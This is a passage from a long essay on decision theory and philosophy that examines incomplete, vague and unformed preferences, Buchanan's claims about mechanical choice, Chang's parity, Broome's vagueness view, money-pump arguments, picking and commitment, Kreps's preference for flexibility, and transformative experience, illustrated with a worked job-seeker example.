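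In the fable of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves because it has no reason to prefer either of two haystacks. Suppose the donkey cannot rank them, even as equal. Both haystacks are still maximal, meaning that the donkey prefers no other option to them. Starving is not maximal, because the donkey prefers either haystack to starving. A donkey that always took the leftmost maximal option would eat, and anyone could predict which haystack it would eat from.

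People often need such a rule because, as Sen observes, they may have to choose before they have finished judging. The job-seeker may reach her deadline before she has made up her mind about pay and free time. In *Reason and Justice*, revised from a 2016 lecture, Sen disputes that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it has identified an optimal option. On his view, the job-seeker has reasoned properly if she rules out C and takes either A or B.

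### Rules without a utility function

A chooser can also have a complete ranking but no utility function, as Helen does with her cars. She ranks them by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used a lexicographic ranking to prove that a complete ranking can lack a utility function.

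The number line cannot hold a separate interval for every level of fuel efficiency. Each interval would contain a fraction, so each level would have its own fraction, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

Helen can nevertheless choose between any two cars with at most two comparisons. However, the example depends on infinitely fine measurement. If a car magazine gives fuel efficiency in whole miles per gallon and scores acceleration from 0 to 9, then 10 × efficiency + acceleration is a utility function for her. The example shows that mechanical choice can work without utility numbers, but it leaves open whether mechanical choice can work without a complete ranking, because Helen's ranking is complete.

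Other rules do not require the chooser to rank options against one another. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon suggested that people often look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find one, which he called *satisficing*. Suppose the job-seeker has her three offers in unopened envelopes and will accept the first that scores at least 4 for pay and 5 for free time. Job A fails, with 3 for free time, while B and C both pass, so she accepts whichever of those two she opens first. Anyone who knows her thresholds and the order of the envelopes can work out what she will do, although she never compares B with C.

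An economist who recorded only the menu and the choice would see her take B from the three jobs on one occasion and C from the same three on another. These choices violate Samuelson's consistency condition, so no strict ranking of the jobs can explain both.

Simon's rule does not fit all behaviour. In the knapsack experiment, participants kept searching long after their average gains had fallen to zero. Murawski and Bossaerts argue that someone who stops on reaching a target would still be making gains just before stopping. They also argue that someone with a target too high to reach would use all the available time, which participants rarely did.

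Gilboa and colleagues describe a different shortcut. A household may first divide its income between saving and spending, perhaps using a rule of thumb such as saving at least 30%, then divide the spending into categories and eventually into particular products. A shopper who budgets this way may buy a scarf as a birthday present but refuse to buy the same scarf on an ordinary day, because the money comes out of a different budget. They regard this method as a reasonable way to handle a problem too hard to solve directly.

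Every such rule amounts to a utility function only on the summary reading. One can give the number 1 to whichever option the rule selects and 0 to the rest, but somebody has to apply the rule before knowing which option gets the 1. The job-seeker with the envelopes would also need new numbers whenever the order changed.

### What remains of claim 1

A more accurate version of claim 1 is that a person's choice is mechanical if she has a complete ranking, settled beliefs, and settled rules for risk and ties, she acts on them, and some algorithm can compare the options on her menu. This allows for a shopper whose best bundle would take decades to find. Buchanan's computer might not choose for her in time to be useful. If she buys whatever her search turns up, her choice may also be mechanical, but the observer then needs to know how she searches.

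A choice can be mechanical without a complete utility function. It is mechanical whenever the person already has a procedure that determines what she picks from the menu in front of her, and a partial ranking or a simple habit is often enough. Buchanan therefore cannot infer from a gap somewhere in her preferences that she faces a real choice today. He would have to show that the gap lies among the maximal options on today's menu and that she has no rule or habit for choosing among them.

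## The different ways a preference can be undefined

When the job-seeker reaches her deadline and says she does not know whether she wants job A or job B, she could be in any of at least six states. Buchanan's claim that there is nothing for a computer to derive is true of only some of them.

- *A preference hidden from the observer.* She has ranked the two options and knows how, but the observer does not. A house-hunter who has decided to buy may tell the estate agent that she is still thinking, in order to keep the price down.
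- *A preference hidden from its owner.* She ranks the options without knowing that she does. A man may say that all his mugs are the same to him, yet always take the blue one, and wash it even when there are clean mugs on the shelf.
- *Indifference.* She ranks the two options as equal, as most shoppers rank two tins of the same soup.
- *Incompleteness.* She finds neither option at least as good as the other, so she prefers neither and does not rank them as equal. Times Higher Education's *Charity or char*, a review of a book by the philosopher Joseph Raz, describes someone with a modest pay rise who could give more to charity or hire a cleaner. The reasons for each are clear but so different that she may be unable to rank them, even as equal.
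- *Vagueness.* It is definite that she prefers one option or is indifferent, but not definite which. Someone may want the quieter of two flats, where one has a loud train every hour and the other a steady hum of traffic. The first is quieter on average and the second has no loud peaks, and nothing in what she means by "quieter" decides between these measures.
- *An unformed preference.* She has no ranking yet but may come to have one by deliberating, by trying the options or by choosing. A new member of a choir may have no view on whether she would rather sing the tune or a harmony, and have a firm one by spring.

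An unformed preference also leaves a gap in the person's ranking until she forms one. From here on, "incomplete preference" means a gap that remains after she has thought the matter through.

### The small improvement test

Indifference and incompleteness are easy to confuse, because in both the person prefers neither option. Suppose the job-seeker's weight on pay is no more definite than "between 0.4 and 0.7". The jobs tie at about 0.556, inside that range, so neither job is ahead at every weight. She might well conclude, mistakenly, that they are equally good.

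To check this, an observer can improve job A slightly and ask again. Let A+ be job A with a pay score of 8.5 instead of 8. A+ beats A at every weight in the range, so she prefers it to A. The weight at which A+ ties with B is given by

8.5w + 3(1 − w) = 4w + 8(1 − w)

which makes w about 0.526. The threshold has fallen from 0.556 to 0.526 but is still inside the range, so neither A+ nor B wins.

She prefers A+ to A. If she also found A and B equally good, then by transitivity she would prefer A+ to B. She does not, so A and B are not equally good to her, and her ranking leaves the comparison between them undefined.

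A preference can remain undefined even after quite large improvements to one option. If job A's pay score rose to 10, the preference would still be undefined, because A would score 5.8 at a weight of 0.4, below B's 6.4. Raising A's score for free time from 3 to 5.5 would settle the preference in A's favour, since A would beat B at both ends of the range, scoring 6.5 at a weight of 0.4 and 7.25 at 0.7.

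The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the Small Improvement Argument to the 1950s. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers later applied it to the question of which option is better, and Ruth Chang gave it its name.

The test can miss a narrow gap. If the weight lay between 0.53 and 0.57, the job-seeker would have no ranking of A and B, but A+ would beat B at every weight in that range, just as if the jobs had been equal. An observer can reduce this risk by trying smaller improvements, because any improvement, however small, breaks a true tie.

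The test can also indicate a gap where there is none. Suppose that the job-seeker's weight is exactly 0.6, but she knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7. She prefers both A and A+ to B, but when asked about each comparison she will say that she cannot tell. The test requires that she does not prefer A+ to B, and "I cannot tell" does not establish that. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes a related objection, that the argument fails to distinguish options that cannot be compared from options whose comparison is vague.

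### Sartre's student

The best-known hard choice in this literature comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in wartime France could go to England to join the Free French Forces or stay at home with his mother, who badly needed him. Suppose he has no preference, then learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. Wang expects he would still have no preference, which would mean the options were not equal.

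In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome imagines a range of versions of the journey. Leaving is better if the journey is easy and the student is likely to contribute a great deal, and staying is better if it is very dangerous and likely to fail. In some versions between these extremes, neither is definitely better, and a slightly safer boat need not change that.

Wang argues that the student's difficulty is not a lack of information, because even if he could predict exactly what he would contribute and how his mother would fare, he would still have to decide how much each matters. That seems right about his ignorance of the consequences, but it does not rule out ignorance of his own preferences. Nobody ran the test on the student, so its result is a guess about what he would have said.

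### Four accounts of hard choices

Philosophers who discuss these cases mostly ask which option is *better*, and a person's preferences may not match the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz connects the two by saying that X is better than Y if people are rationally required to prefer X. In some other cases, either preference is rationally permissible. The student might then have a definite preference for staying even though staying is not better. The four accounts below can be read as accounts of value or of preference, but only the preference reading bears on Buchanan.

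Raz held that some options are *incomparable*. Neither is better, they are not equal, and nothing else can be said about how they compare overall. His example was a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. He also imagined being offered a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Many people would find this insulting, and Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He did not think that companionship is worth more than the money, because that would imply that anyone who took the money was acting against reason.

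Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. Another difficulty is that very different things are often easy to compare. A brilliant career in music is better than a dismal one in law, so a difference in kind cannot by itself prevent comparison.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, builds on this second point. She argues that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. Her main argument is about the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo:

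1. Neither seems more creative than the other, and by the small improvement test they are not equally creative.
2. Imagine a line of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last in one respect. It ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so is comparable with him.
3. A small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable.
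4. Working back up the line, Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between them, a fourth must.

Chang's argument depends most on its third step. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that if "comparable" is vague, Chang's chain resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grains one at a time eventually does. If "comparable" is precise, he thinks, the argument either assumes what it should prove or will not persuade anyone who doubts it. *Parity and Comparability* also disputes this step.

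The job-seeker's weights illustrate the problem. With a pay score of 6.1, job A loses to B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. With a pay score of 6.2, A wins at 0.7, by 5.24 to 5.20, and still loses at 0.4. A small change in one respect has turned a clear ranking into a case where none of the usual three relations holds. Chang could call the new relation parity, but then she needs some other reason to think it is a relation and not the lack of one. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies to her critics that her principle holds only in certain cases, and she thinks the comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo is one of them.

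John Broome argues that hard cases are *vague*. He calls each acceptable way of making a vague word precise a *sharpening*, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. For the flats, average noise and peak noise are two sharpenings of "quieter". They put the flats in opposite orders, so neither flat is definitely quieter.

Since everyone accepts that "better" is vague to some extent, Broome asks whether anything besides vagueness is needed to explain hard cases. He thinks that vagueness also explains why hard cases come in degrees. As the student's journey becomes safer, the case for leaving becomes stronger because, on Broome's view, leaving is better than staying on more of the sharpenings. If there were a zone in which leaving was definitely neither better nor worse than staying, nor equal to it, making the journey safer would not change how the two compared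 within that zone.

Broome once made a more ambitious argument from what he called the *collapsing principle*. Under this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers holidays in large countries to holidays in ones that are not, and does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, so France must be definitely not large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but it can no longer support his argument.

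Chang's main reply is that people can settle a vague question by stipulation, but not a hard choice. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. A teacher who cannot decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful can stipulate that Timmy's is, but the question of how the paintings compare is still open. Chang chose a trivial case because some defenders of vagueness attribute the lingering doubt to anxiety about high stakes. The reply is less convincing for the flats. If the house-hunter decides that "quieter" will mean lower average noise, she may wonder whether average noise is what she ought to mind, but this looks like a new question about what to want.

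*Epistemicists* hold that either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but we cannot tell which. They treat a hard choice as a kind of ignorance that no amount of thought or research will remove. Many people find it hard to accept Broome's view that it is definitely true that A is better than, worse than or equal to B, although none of the three is definitely true. Epistemicism avoids this logical difficulty by holding that exactly one of them is true. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion from language, arguing that the logic of any comparative requires one thing to be at least as tall, or as good, as the other.

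The usual reply is that nothing seems to make the hidden answer true. If the job-seeker's weight is exactly 0.6137, something about her should make it so. Her past choices might narrow the range and future deliberation might move it, but it is hard to see what in her mind or behaviour would fix the fourth decimal place. This objection seems stronger against epistemicism about preferences than against epistemicism about value, because a preference is a fact about a particular person.

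If the epistemicists are right about preferences, every apparent gap in a person's preferences is really a preference the person has but doesn't know about, so such gaps never make Buchanan's claim 3 true of anyone. On Broome's account, there are many utility functions, one for each sharpening, and no single one for a computer to find. If options are incomparable or on a par, no single function represents the person's ranking either.

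### Preferences as sets of utility functions

A ranking with gaps can still have an exact mathematical description. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume that people can compare every pair of options. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the usual axioms, even as a standard of rationality. In his theory, if a person prefers X to Y, then X has the higher utility, but a higher utility does not imply a preference. For example, at a weight of 0.5, job B scores 6.0 and job A scores 5.5, although the job-seeker does not prefer B to A. One of the paper's theorems was false as stated, and Aumann's 1964 correction repairs it with stronger assumptions, for example that a finite number of linear functions defines the ranking.

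A single function of this kind loses information, because it does not show where the gaps are. The standard remedy is to use several functions and require them to agree. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, study preferences over lotteries that may be incomplete but otherwise meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They prove that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, which any finite set meets, there is a set U of utility functions such that

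X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u(X) is at least that of u(Y) for every u in U.

The person prefers X to Y if at least one function in the set ranks X higher and none ranks Y higher. She is indifferent if every function gives X and Y the same expected value. Her ranking has a gap if some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher.

For the job-seeker, two functions are enough, one for each end of her range.

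| Weight on pay | Job A | Job A+ | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.85 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and B above C. Neither ranks C above A, and one ranks A above C. They rank A and B differently, and also A+ and B. Adding functions for the weights in between would not change the preference, so different sets of functions can describe the same preference. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique apart from such differences.

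On this description, a person can, surprisingly, prefer one gamble to another even though she has no preference between their outcomes whichever way the coin lands. The philosopher Caspar Hare discusses such cases. Let B+ be job B with its pay score raised from 4 to 4.5. Gamble X gives the job-seeker A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails, while gamble Y gives her B on heads and A on tails. She has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. Yet she prefers X, because it has the higher expected worth at both weights, 5.9 against 5.7 at 0.4 and 6.2 against 5.85 at 0.7. Hare also concludes that people should take the improved gamble, since it offers the same chances of slightly better jobs.

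Gaps can also come from beliefs. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a model in which a person has a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and prefers an option only if it does better on all of them. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this "indecisiveness in beliefs" and distinguishes it from "indecisiveness in tastes". Suppose the job-seeker's weight is exactly 0.6, but she can say only that her chance of getting on with the manager at job A is between 70% and 90%. Using the earlier figures, A's expected worth is between 5.4 and 5.8, and B's is 5.6, so she has no preference even though her tastes are settled. Meeting the manager might narrow the range enough to give her one.

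The four accounts are all compatible with the same mathematics. For Raz, the whole set of functions describes a ranking with gaps, and for Broome, each function is a sharpening. For an epistemicist, one function is the true one, and the set includes the others only because we don't know which one it is.

### Whether incomplete preferences are irrational

The main argument that gaps are irrational is a version of the money pump. The stamp collector lost money because her preferences ran in a circle. The job-seeker's preferences do not, but a dealer may still be able to exploit her. Suppose that she holds an offer of A+:

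1. The dealer offers to swap it for B. She has no preference between the two, so she agrees.
2. The dealer offers to swap B for A. Again she has no preference, so she agrees. She now holds A, which she likes less than the A+ she started with.
3. The dealer offers A+ back for a fee of £10. She prefers A+ to A by more than £10, so she pays.

She is back where she began and £10 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the process.

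The argument is weaker than the one against circular preferences, because the stamp collector wants each swap, while the job-seeker merely has no preference against the first two. She could refuse either of those without acting against any of her preferences, so the argument shows at most that she is *at risk* of exploitation.

She can also remove the risk by never swapping what she has for an option that is worse than one she has already given up. She may still exchange A+ for B, but when the dealer then offers A, she keeps B, because A is worse than the A+ she gave up. Under this rule, no series of swaps can leave her with something worse than she held before. The rule needs an exception for bad luck. If B's employer goes bankrupt and the alternative is no job, she should accept A.

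The rule's drawback is that her choices now depend on her history. Someone with the same preferences who had never held A+ would be free to swap B for A. An observer who sees only today's offer might conclude that one of them prefers B and the other does not. She also has to remember what she has turned down. These requirements seem modest, and people meet them whenever they decline to reopen a decision.

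Broome once defended a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that someone who chooses law over music has thereby also chosen law over any less successful musical career. She may change her mind later, but she must then disown the first choice, because endorsing both choices at once would be a mistake.

His later chapter applies a similar sequence to Sartre's student. One day the student turns down a fairly safe journey to England to stay with his mother, and the next day he takes a more dangerous journey, the only one now available. He ends up with something definitely worse than the safe journey. If the options were truly incomparable, Broome argues, each choice was permissible and it is hard to say where the student went wrong. If the comparison was vague, then on any sharpening either the safe journey was better than staying, so he was wrong to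 turn it down, or staying was at least as good as the safe journey and therefore better than the dangerous one, so he was wrong to leave. At least one of his choices was a mistake on every sharpening, although it may not be definite which.

Chang thinks this counts *against* vagueness. Suppose someone chooses interior design over banking, then soon moves to a banking job just like the one she turned down but without the bonus. On Chang's view she need not have made a mistake, because hard choices leave people free to change direction, even if they lose something by it. This is plausible if she has learned something about herself or come to want something different, but much less plausible if she drifts between jobs while thinking about them just as before. The rule about options already given up fits both judgements, provided that a real change of mind can reset it.

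The money pump therefore gives a person with incomplete preferences a good reason to keep track of her choices, but it does not show that she must rank every pair of options.

### What each state predicts

An observer might try to tell the six states apart by their effects on behaviour, for example by repeating a question. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that someone who must choose between options she cannot compare may pick at random, and so reverse her choice when the question is repeated. A machine designed on the assumption that she has a complete ranking would then classify her as irrational.

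A person's answers may vary because she is indifferent, even if her preferences have no gap, and she may answer consistently despite a gap because she remembers what she said last time. Behaviour alone probably cannot distinguish incomplete preferences from vague ones, because their effects are so similar.

The predictions in the table assume that the person has no fixed habit for breaking ties and that her choices follow whatever ranking she has. "More information" means information about the options, and the repeated question is a forced choice, in which she has to name one of them.

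| State | Small improvement to one option | Repeated question | More information | Option to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the observer | Her choice stays the same unless the options were close | Same answer | Changes her choice only if the facts surprise her | She has no need of it, except to bargain |
| Hidden from its owner | She may say she cannot tell, but her choices still follow her ranking | Mostly the same answer | Little help, unless she also looks at her own past choices | She may accept, to find out what she wants |
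| Indifference | The improved option wins | Answers may vary | The tie remains unless the facts reveal a difference | Not worth paying for |
| Incompleteness | Usually still no preference | Answers may vary | Can close a gap in beliefs but not one in tastes | She may accept, but waiting alone does not help |
| Vagueness | Usually still nothing definite, though the improved option gains ground | Answers may vary | Little help, because the facts do not make her standard precise | Helps only if she settles on a more precise standard |
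| Unformed preference | Usually still no preference, though the question may start her thinking | Answers may vary at first and then settle | May help her form a preference, though deliberation may be enough | Useful if it gives her time to think or to try the options |

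## Whether an unsettled preference makes a choice a real decision

Claim 2 holds that if a person's preferences are not fully settled, her choice is real and nobody can predict it. Whether this is true depends on what "real" means. A choice might be real in any of these ways:

- It is *open*. As she sees it, she could take either option.
- It is *unsettled*. Her existing preferences do not rank the options, even as equal.
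- It is *unpredictable*. Nobody could work out beforehand what she will do, however much they knew about her.

An unsettled preference, an unpredictable choice and a feeling that the choice is open do not always go together. Sugden has chosen between coffee and Coke hundreds of times in five years and, as far as he can remember, has never taken the Coke. His preference is settled and anyone could predict his order, yet the choice feels open to him because he could have the Coke but doesn't want it. A job-seeker with an unsettled preference who always takes the first offer to arrive is just as easy to predict. If she instead ranks two jobs as exactly equal and tosses a coin, her preference is settled but nobody can predict the result.

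Buchanan moves from "unsettled" to "unpredictable" within one sentence, without an argument. He had just said that settled preferences make a choice mechanical, and he seems to have inferred that unsettled ones make it unpredictable. That is like inferring that a street is dry because it has not rained, when someone may have washed it.

The inference would work if people could predict choices only from preferences, but Buchanan himself did not believe this. In a 1979 passage that Sugden quotes, Buchanan asks who can claim credit for results that others could have predicted from a person's genes or social environment. His answer is self-creation, but he does not explain why someone with unsettled wants should be any freer of her genes and upbringing than someone with settled ones.

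He had made a more modest version of the point two years before the article, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). There he and Gordon Tullock wrote that economists cannot predict the exact make-up of national output, because this would take "omniscience, not science". Taken at face value, this is a limit on what economists can know, and an omniscient observer could still make the prediction.

Sugden also worries about the political consequences of tying freedom to unpredictability. A planner could argue that a man who orders coffee every day has no use for a longer menu. Sugden wants Coke to stay on the menu because he may want it one day, and he doesn't think he has to be unpredictable to ask for that.

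Claim 2 is therefore false if "real" means unpredictable. But a choice that people's preferences don't settle might still be real in some other sense, depending on how they make it.

### Picking

People sometimes take one of several options without preferring it to the others. "Picking and Choosing" (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, calls this *picking*. It reserves "choosing" for cases in which what a person takes depends on "the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives, a definition quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1985) gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets. You want one and may take only one, but you have no reason to take any particular one.

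Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser hold that a person without a preference can only pick, which is almost the reverse of Buchanan's usage, where settled preferences leave nothing to choose. The disagreement is partly about words, but it creates a problem for Buchanan. If lacking a preference were enough to make a choice real, a person who grabbed one of two jobs without thinking would be making as real a decision as one who had agonised for weeks.

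Picking is common, and it can be quite regular. In *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, Pettigrew points out that people pick even between things that differ, if they don't know or care about the differences. They may also adopt a policy, such as always taking the left-hand can of soup. Anyone who has watched a shopper do this can predict which can she will take, but would be wrong to infer that she prefers it, since she adopted the policy because she had no preference.

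The 1977 definition of picking concerned indifference, but people can also pick when there is a gap in their preferences. According to *The Concept of Picking*, whenever reasons fail to single out one option, a person must rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Suppose the job-seeker signs the contract for job A because it was on top of the pile. An observer who knew about her and the pile could have predicted this. The gap in her preferences meant that a preference between the jobs couldn't have caused her choice, but many other things still could.

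Picking suits some choices better than others. Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but a coin toss seems the wrong way for Sartre's student to decide between staying with his mother and going to war. Jitendranath, in *Optimization and Beyond*, defines a hard choice as one that a person cannot make with a rational justification, and argues that gaps in preferences produce such choices. Sen would disagree, since he thinks it is reasonable to choose any option as long as the person prefers no other option to it. But even if Sen is right and the student may toss a coin, many people would feel that he had avoided making the decision.

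### Weights and commitments

Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), suggested that reasons often come without fixed weights, and that people give them weights as they decide. Suppose the job-seeker's weight on pay is no more definite than "between 0.5 and 0.7". On Nozick's account, she gives pay a weight above 5/9 and takes job A because pay now matters that much to her, rather than discovering that the weight was 0.6 all along. Nozick compared this to measurement in quantum mechanics, where, on one common interpretation, a particle has no definite position until someone measures it. The new weight then guides her later decisions as a precedent guides a court, though she can overturn it.

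The precedent makes this different from picking. Suppose that after a year in job A her employer offers her shorter hours for less money, which would cut her pay score from 8 to 3 and raise her free time score from 3 to 9. The new terms tie with the old ones when the weight on pay is 6/11, or about 0.545, so her original range left this comparison open as well. If she gave pay a weight above 5/9 when she took the job, she must now refuse the shorter hours or change her mind about how much pay matters. If she merely picked job A, she can accept the new terms without changing her mind.

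Rationalisation can produce the same behaviour. She might sign the contract on top of the pile, tell herself afterwards that she must care a lot about money, and refuse the shorter hours to stay consistent with that story. An observer would see the same two decisions in both cases, but the weight explains the first decision on Nozick's account, while the contract's place on the pile explains it when she is rationalising.

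But if nothing explains why she gave pay a weight of 0.6 and not 0.52, she has still picked arbitrarily, only between weights rather than jobs. Nozick saw this difficulty and replied that someone can adopt a conception of herself and her life that supports both the weights and the adoption of that conception. This makes her decision coherent, but a conception that favoured free time might have been just as coherent.

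Chang describes the same step as a *commitment*. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang (2012) argues that if hard choices were cases of incomparability, people would be implausibly wrong about what it is like to face one. She thinks the options are on a par, and that this leaves room for the will. In a series of papers, she distinguishes *given* reasons, which people have regardless of what they will, from *will-based* reasons, which they create by committing themselves to something. If the given reasons leave the two jobs on a par, the job-seeker can commit herself to spending her evenings with her children, which gives her a new reason to take job B. Chang contrasts this with *drifting*, in which someone takes job B because it is the easier path, without committing herself to it.

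Chang holds that commitments create reasons only where the given reasons have run out, which is her answer to the worry that people could make anything reasonable, even cruelty, by committing to it. It is less clear why a reason that someone can create at will should bind her once job B becomes dull, since she could presumably cancel it at will too. Nozick's difficulty also applies to commitments, because the given reasons did not favour committing to evenings at home over committing to earning more.

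In *The Act of Choice*, the philosopher Richard Holton agrees that people's prior beliefs and desires do not determine what they choose, and he thinks they need to choose because they often cannot judge what is best. But he argues that this is compatible with determinism. He also distinguishes choice from random picking, because people often exercise abilities in choosing. An experienced nurse, for example, may be unable to say which of two patients is sicker and still go to the right one first. If the job-seeker chooses like the nurse, she may have had a preference all along without knowing it.

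Deciding, as Nozick and Chang describe it, differs from picking and then rationalising, though the difference is easier to state than to observe. Unlike someone who picks a can of soup, someone who commits herself takes on something she can live up to or betray. Rationalisation may well be common, as some experiments suggest that people come to like what they have already chosen. But when someone does settle a weight or make a commitment, her choice is real in a sense that Sugden's coffee order is not, because it settles what she wants. It can still be predictable, and her sister may have known for weeks that she would choose the evenings with her children.

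### Uncertainty about future tastes

Many economists would instead attribute the job-seeker's hesitation to uncertainty about what she will want later, not to a gap in her preferences. David Kreps developed this idea in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), where he considered a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it.

Suppose the job-seeker can accept job A today, accept job B today, or ask for both offers to stay open for a month. She expects to know her weight on pay by the end of the month, and thinks it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7.

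| What she does today | Worth if her weight is 0.4 | Worth if her weight is 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept job A | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| Accept job B | 6.4 | 5.2 | 5.80 |
| Keep both offers open | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.45 |

With both offers open, she will take B if her weight is 0.4 and A if it is 0.7. The month is therefore worth up to 0.65 to her. Someone certain of her future tastes would give up nothing for the month, because she would value a menu only as much as its best option.

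Kreps started from a person's ranking of menus, which he assumed to be complete and transitive, and added two conditions. First, extra options never make a menu worse. Second, if adding certain options to a menu makes no difference, then adding them to a larger menu that contains it makes no difference either. He proved that when there are finitely many options, anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu M by the formula

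V(M) = the sum, over all tastes s on the list, of the highest u(x, s) for any option x in M

Here u(x, s) is the utility of option x under taste s, multiplied by the probability of that taste. For the menu of both jobs, the sum is half of 6.4 plus half of 6.5, or 6.45.

The theorem does not show that she has such a list in mind, and many different lists can fit the same ranking of menus. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini narrowed the possibilities in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001). They showed that, for menus of lotteries and under further conditions, a person's ranking of the menus determines the set of future tastes but not their probabilities, because halving a taste's probability and doubling its utilities leaves its contribution to the sum unchanged. Their framework also covers people who want fewer options, such as a dieter who would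 rather not see cake on the menu.

If someone can list the possible tastes and weight them, the choice is again a matter of computation. A program with the table above would recommend that the job-seeker ask for the month, and could then choose the job for her when the month ended. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, points out more generally that no choice is difficult in principle within rational choice theory. If the aim is to maximise some value, only the calculation can be difficult.

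This is a serious alternative to Buchanan's account, because it explains why people hesitate, put off decisions and want options they may never use. It even fits his reason for valuing liberty, which is that people do not know who they will want to become.

But the rival account also assumes that a person has a complete ranking of menus, as Kreps's model does. Someone who cannot rank two jobs may also be unable to say whether she would give up £500 for another month. The model also treats her future weight as something she will find out, like next month's weather. If she has to settle the weight herself, waiting a month will not help her. Wang agrees with Chang that people can form a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new. An economist can still assign probabilities to the outcome of her deliberation, but for the job-seeker these would be predictions about her own decision.

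### Tastes that nobody can list in advance

Some decisions may change a person so much that she cannot fill in the table at all. Ullmann-Margalit calls this *opting*. The decision transforms the person's central beliefs and desires, she cannot go back, and she knows both when she makes it. She keeps thinking about the option she rejected, and it may become a standard by which she judges her life. Possible examples are Edward VIII's decision to give up the British throne to marry, and a talented young person's choice between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a physicist.

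Such a person has to decide from her present beliefs and desires, but she will judge her later actions by new ones that she cannot predict. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual notion of a rational choice, as the best way to satisfy one's desires given one's beliefs, is inadequate here. She leaves open whether people can opt *reasonably*.

L. A. Paul developed a similar argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something that she could not have learned in any other way, as when she tastes a durian for the first time. Others change what she cares about. Having a first child may do both, and Paul argues that this undermines the usual way of deciding:

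1. To compare having a child with not having one, a woman must give each outcome a value.
2. The value of having a child depends largely on what it will be like for her.
3. She cannot know what it will be like until she has one.
4. She therefore cannot give that outcome a value, and her present preferences may not survive the experience anyway.

Paul suggests that she can still decide rationally if she instead asks whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be.

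Critics have mostly disputed the claim that someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't know how good it is. People who have never been bitten by a shark know that it would be bad, and Paul accepts cases like this. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that testimony can give people such knowledge in many more cases, because they can learn from parents how having children tends to turn out. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in the same year that someone can form reasonable expectations about the value of an experience she has never had. If the woman thinks that having a child might be worth 2, 6 or 10 to her, with equal probability, its expected value is 6, and she can compare that with the value of her present life.

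Paul replies that evidence about other parents may not tell a woman how *she* would respond. Paul also thinks that someone who leaves such a decision to statistics is no longer making it from her own point of view. The first reply gives the woman a reason to be less certain, but she can include that uncertainty in the calculation. The second is about what makes a decision one's own and does not show that the calculation is impossible.

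Pettigrew asks a harder question, which is whether a person whose values will change should appeal to her current values or her later ones. Suppose someone is thinking of emigrating. By her present values, staying is worth 6 and going is worth 4, but by the values she would acquire abroad, staying is worth 3 and going is worth 9. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. If her present values get a weight of v and her later ones 1 − v, going scores higher whenever v is below 0.75. But she still has to settle v, which may be no more definite than the job-seeker's weight on pay.

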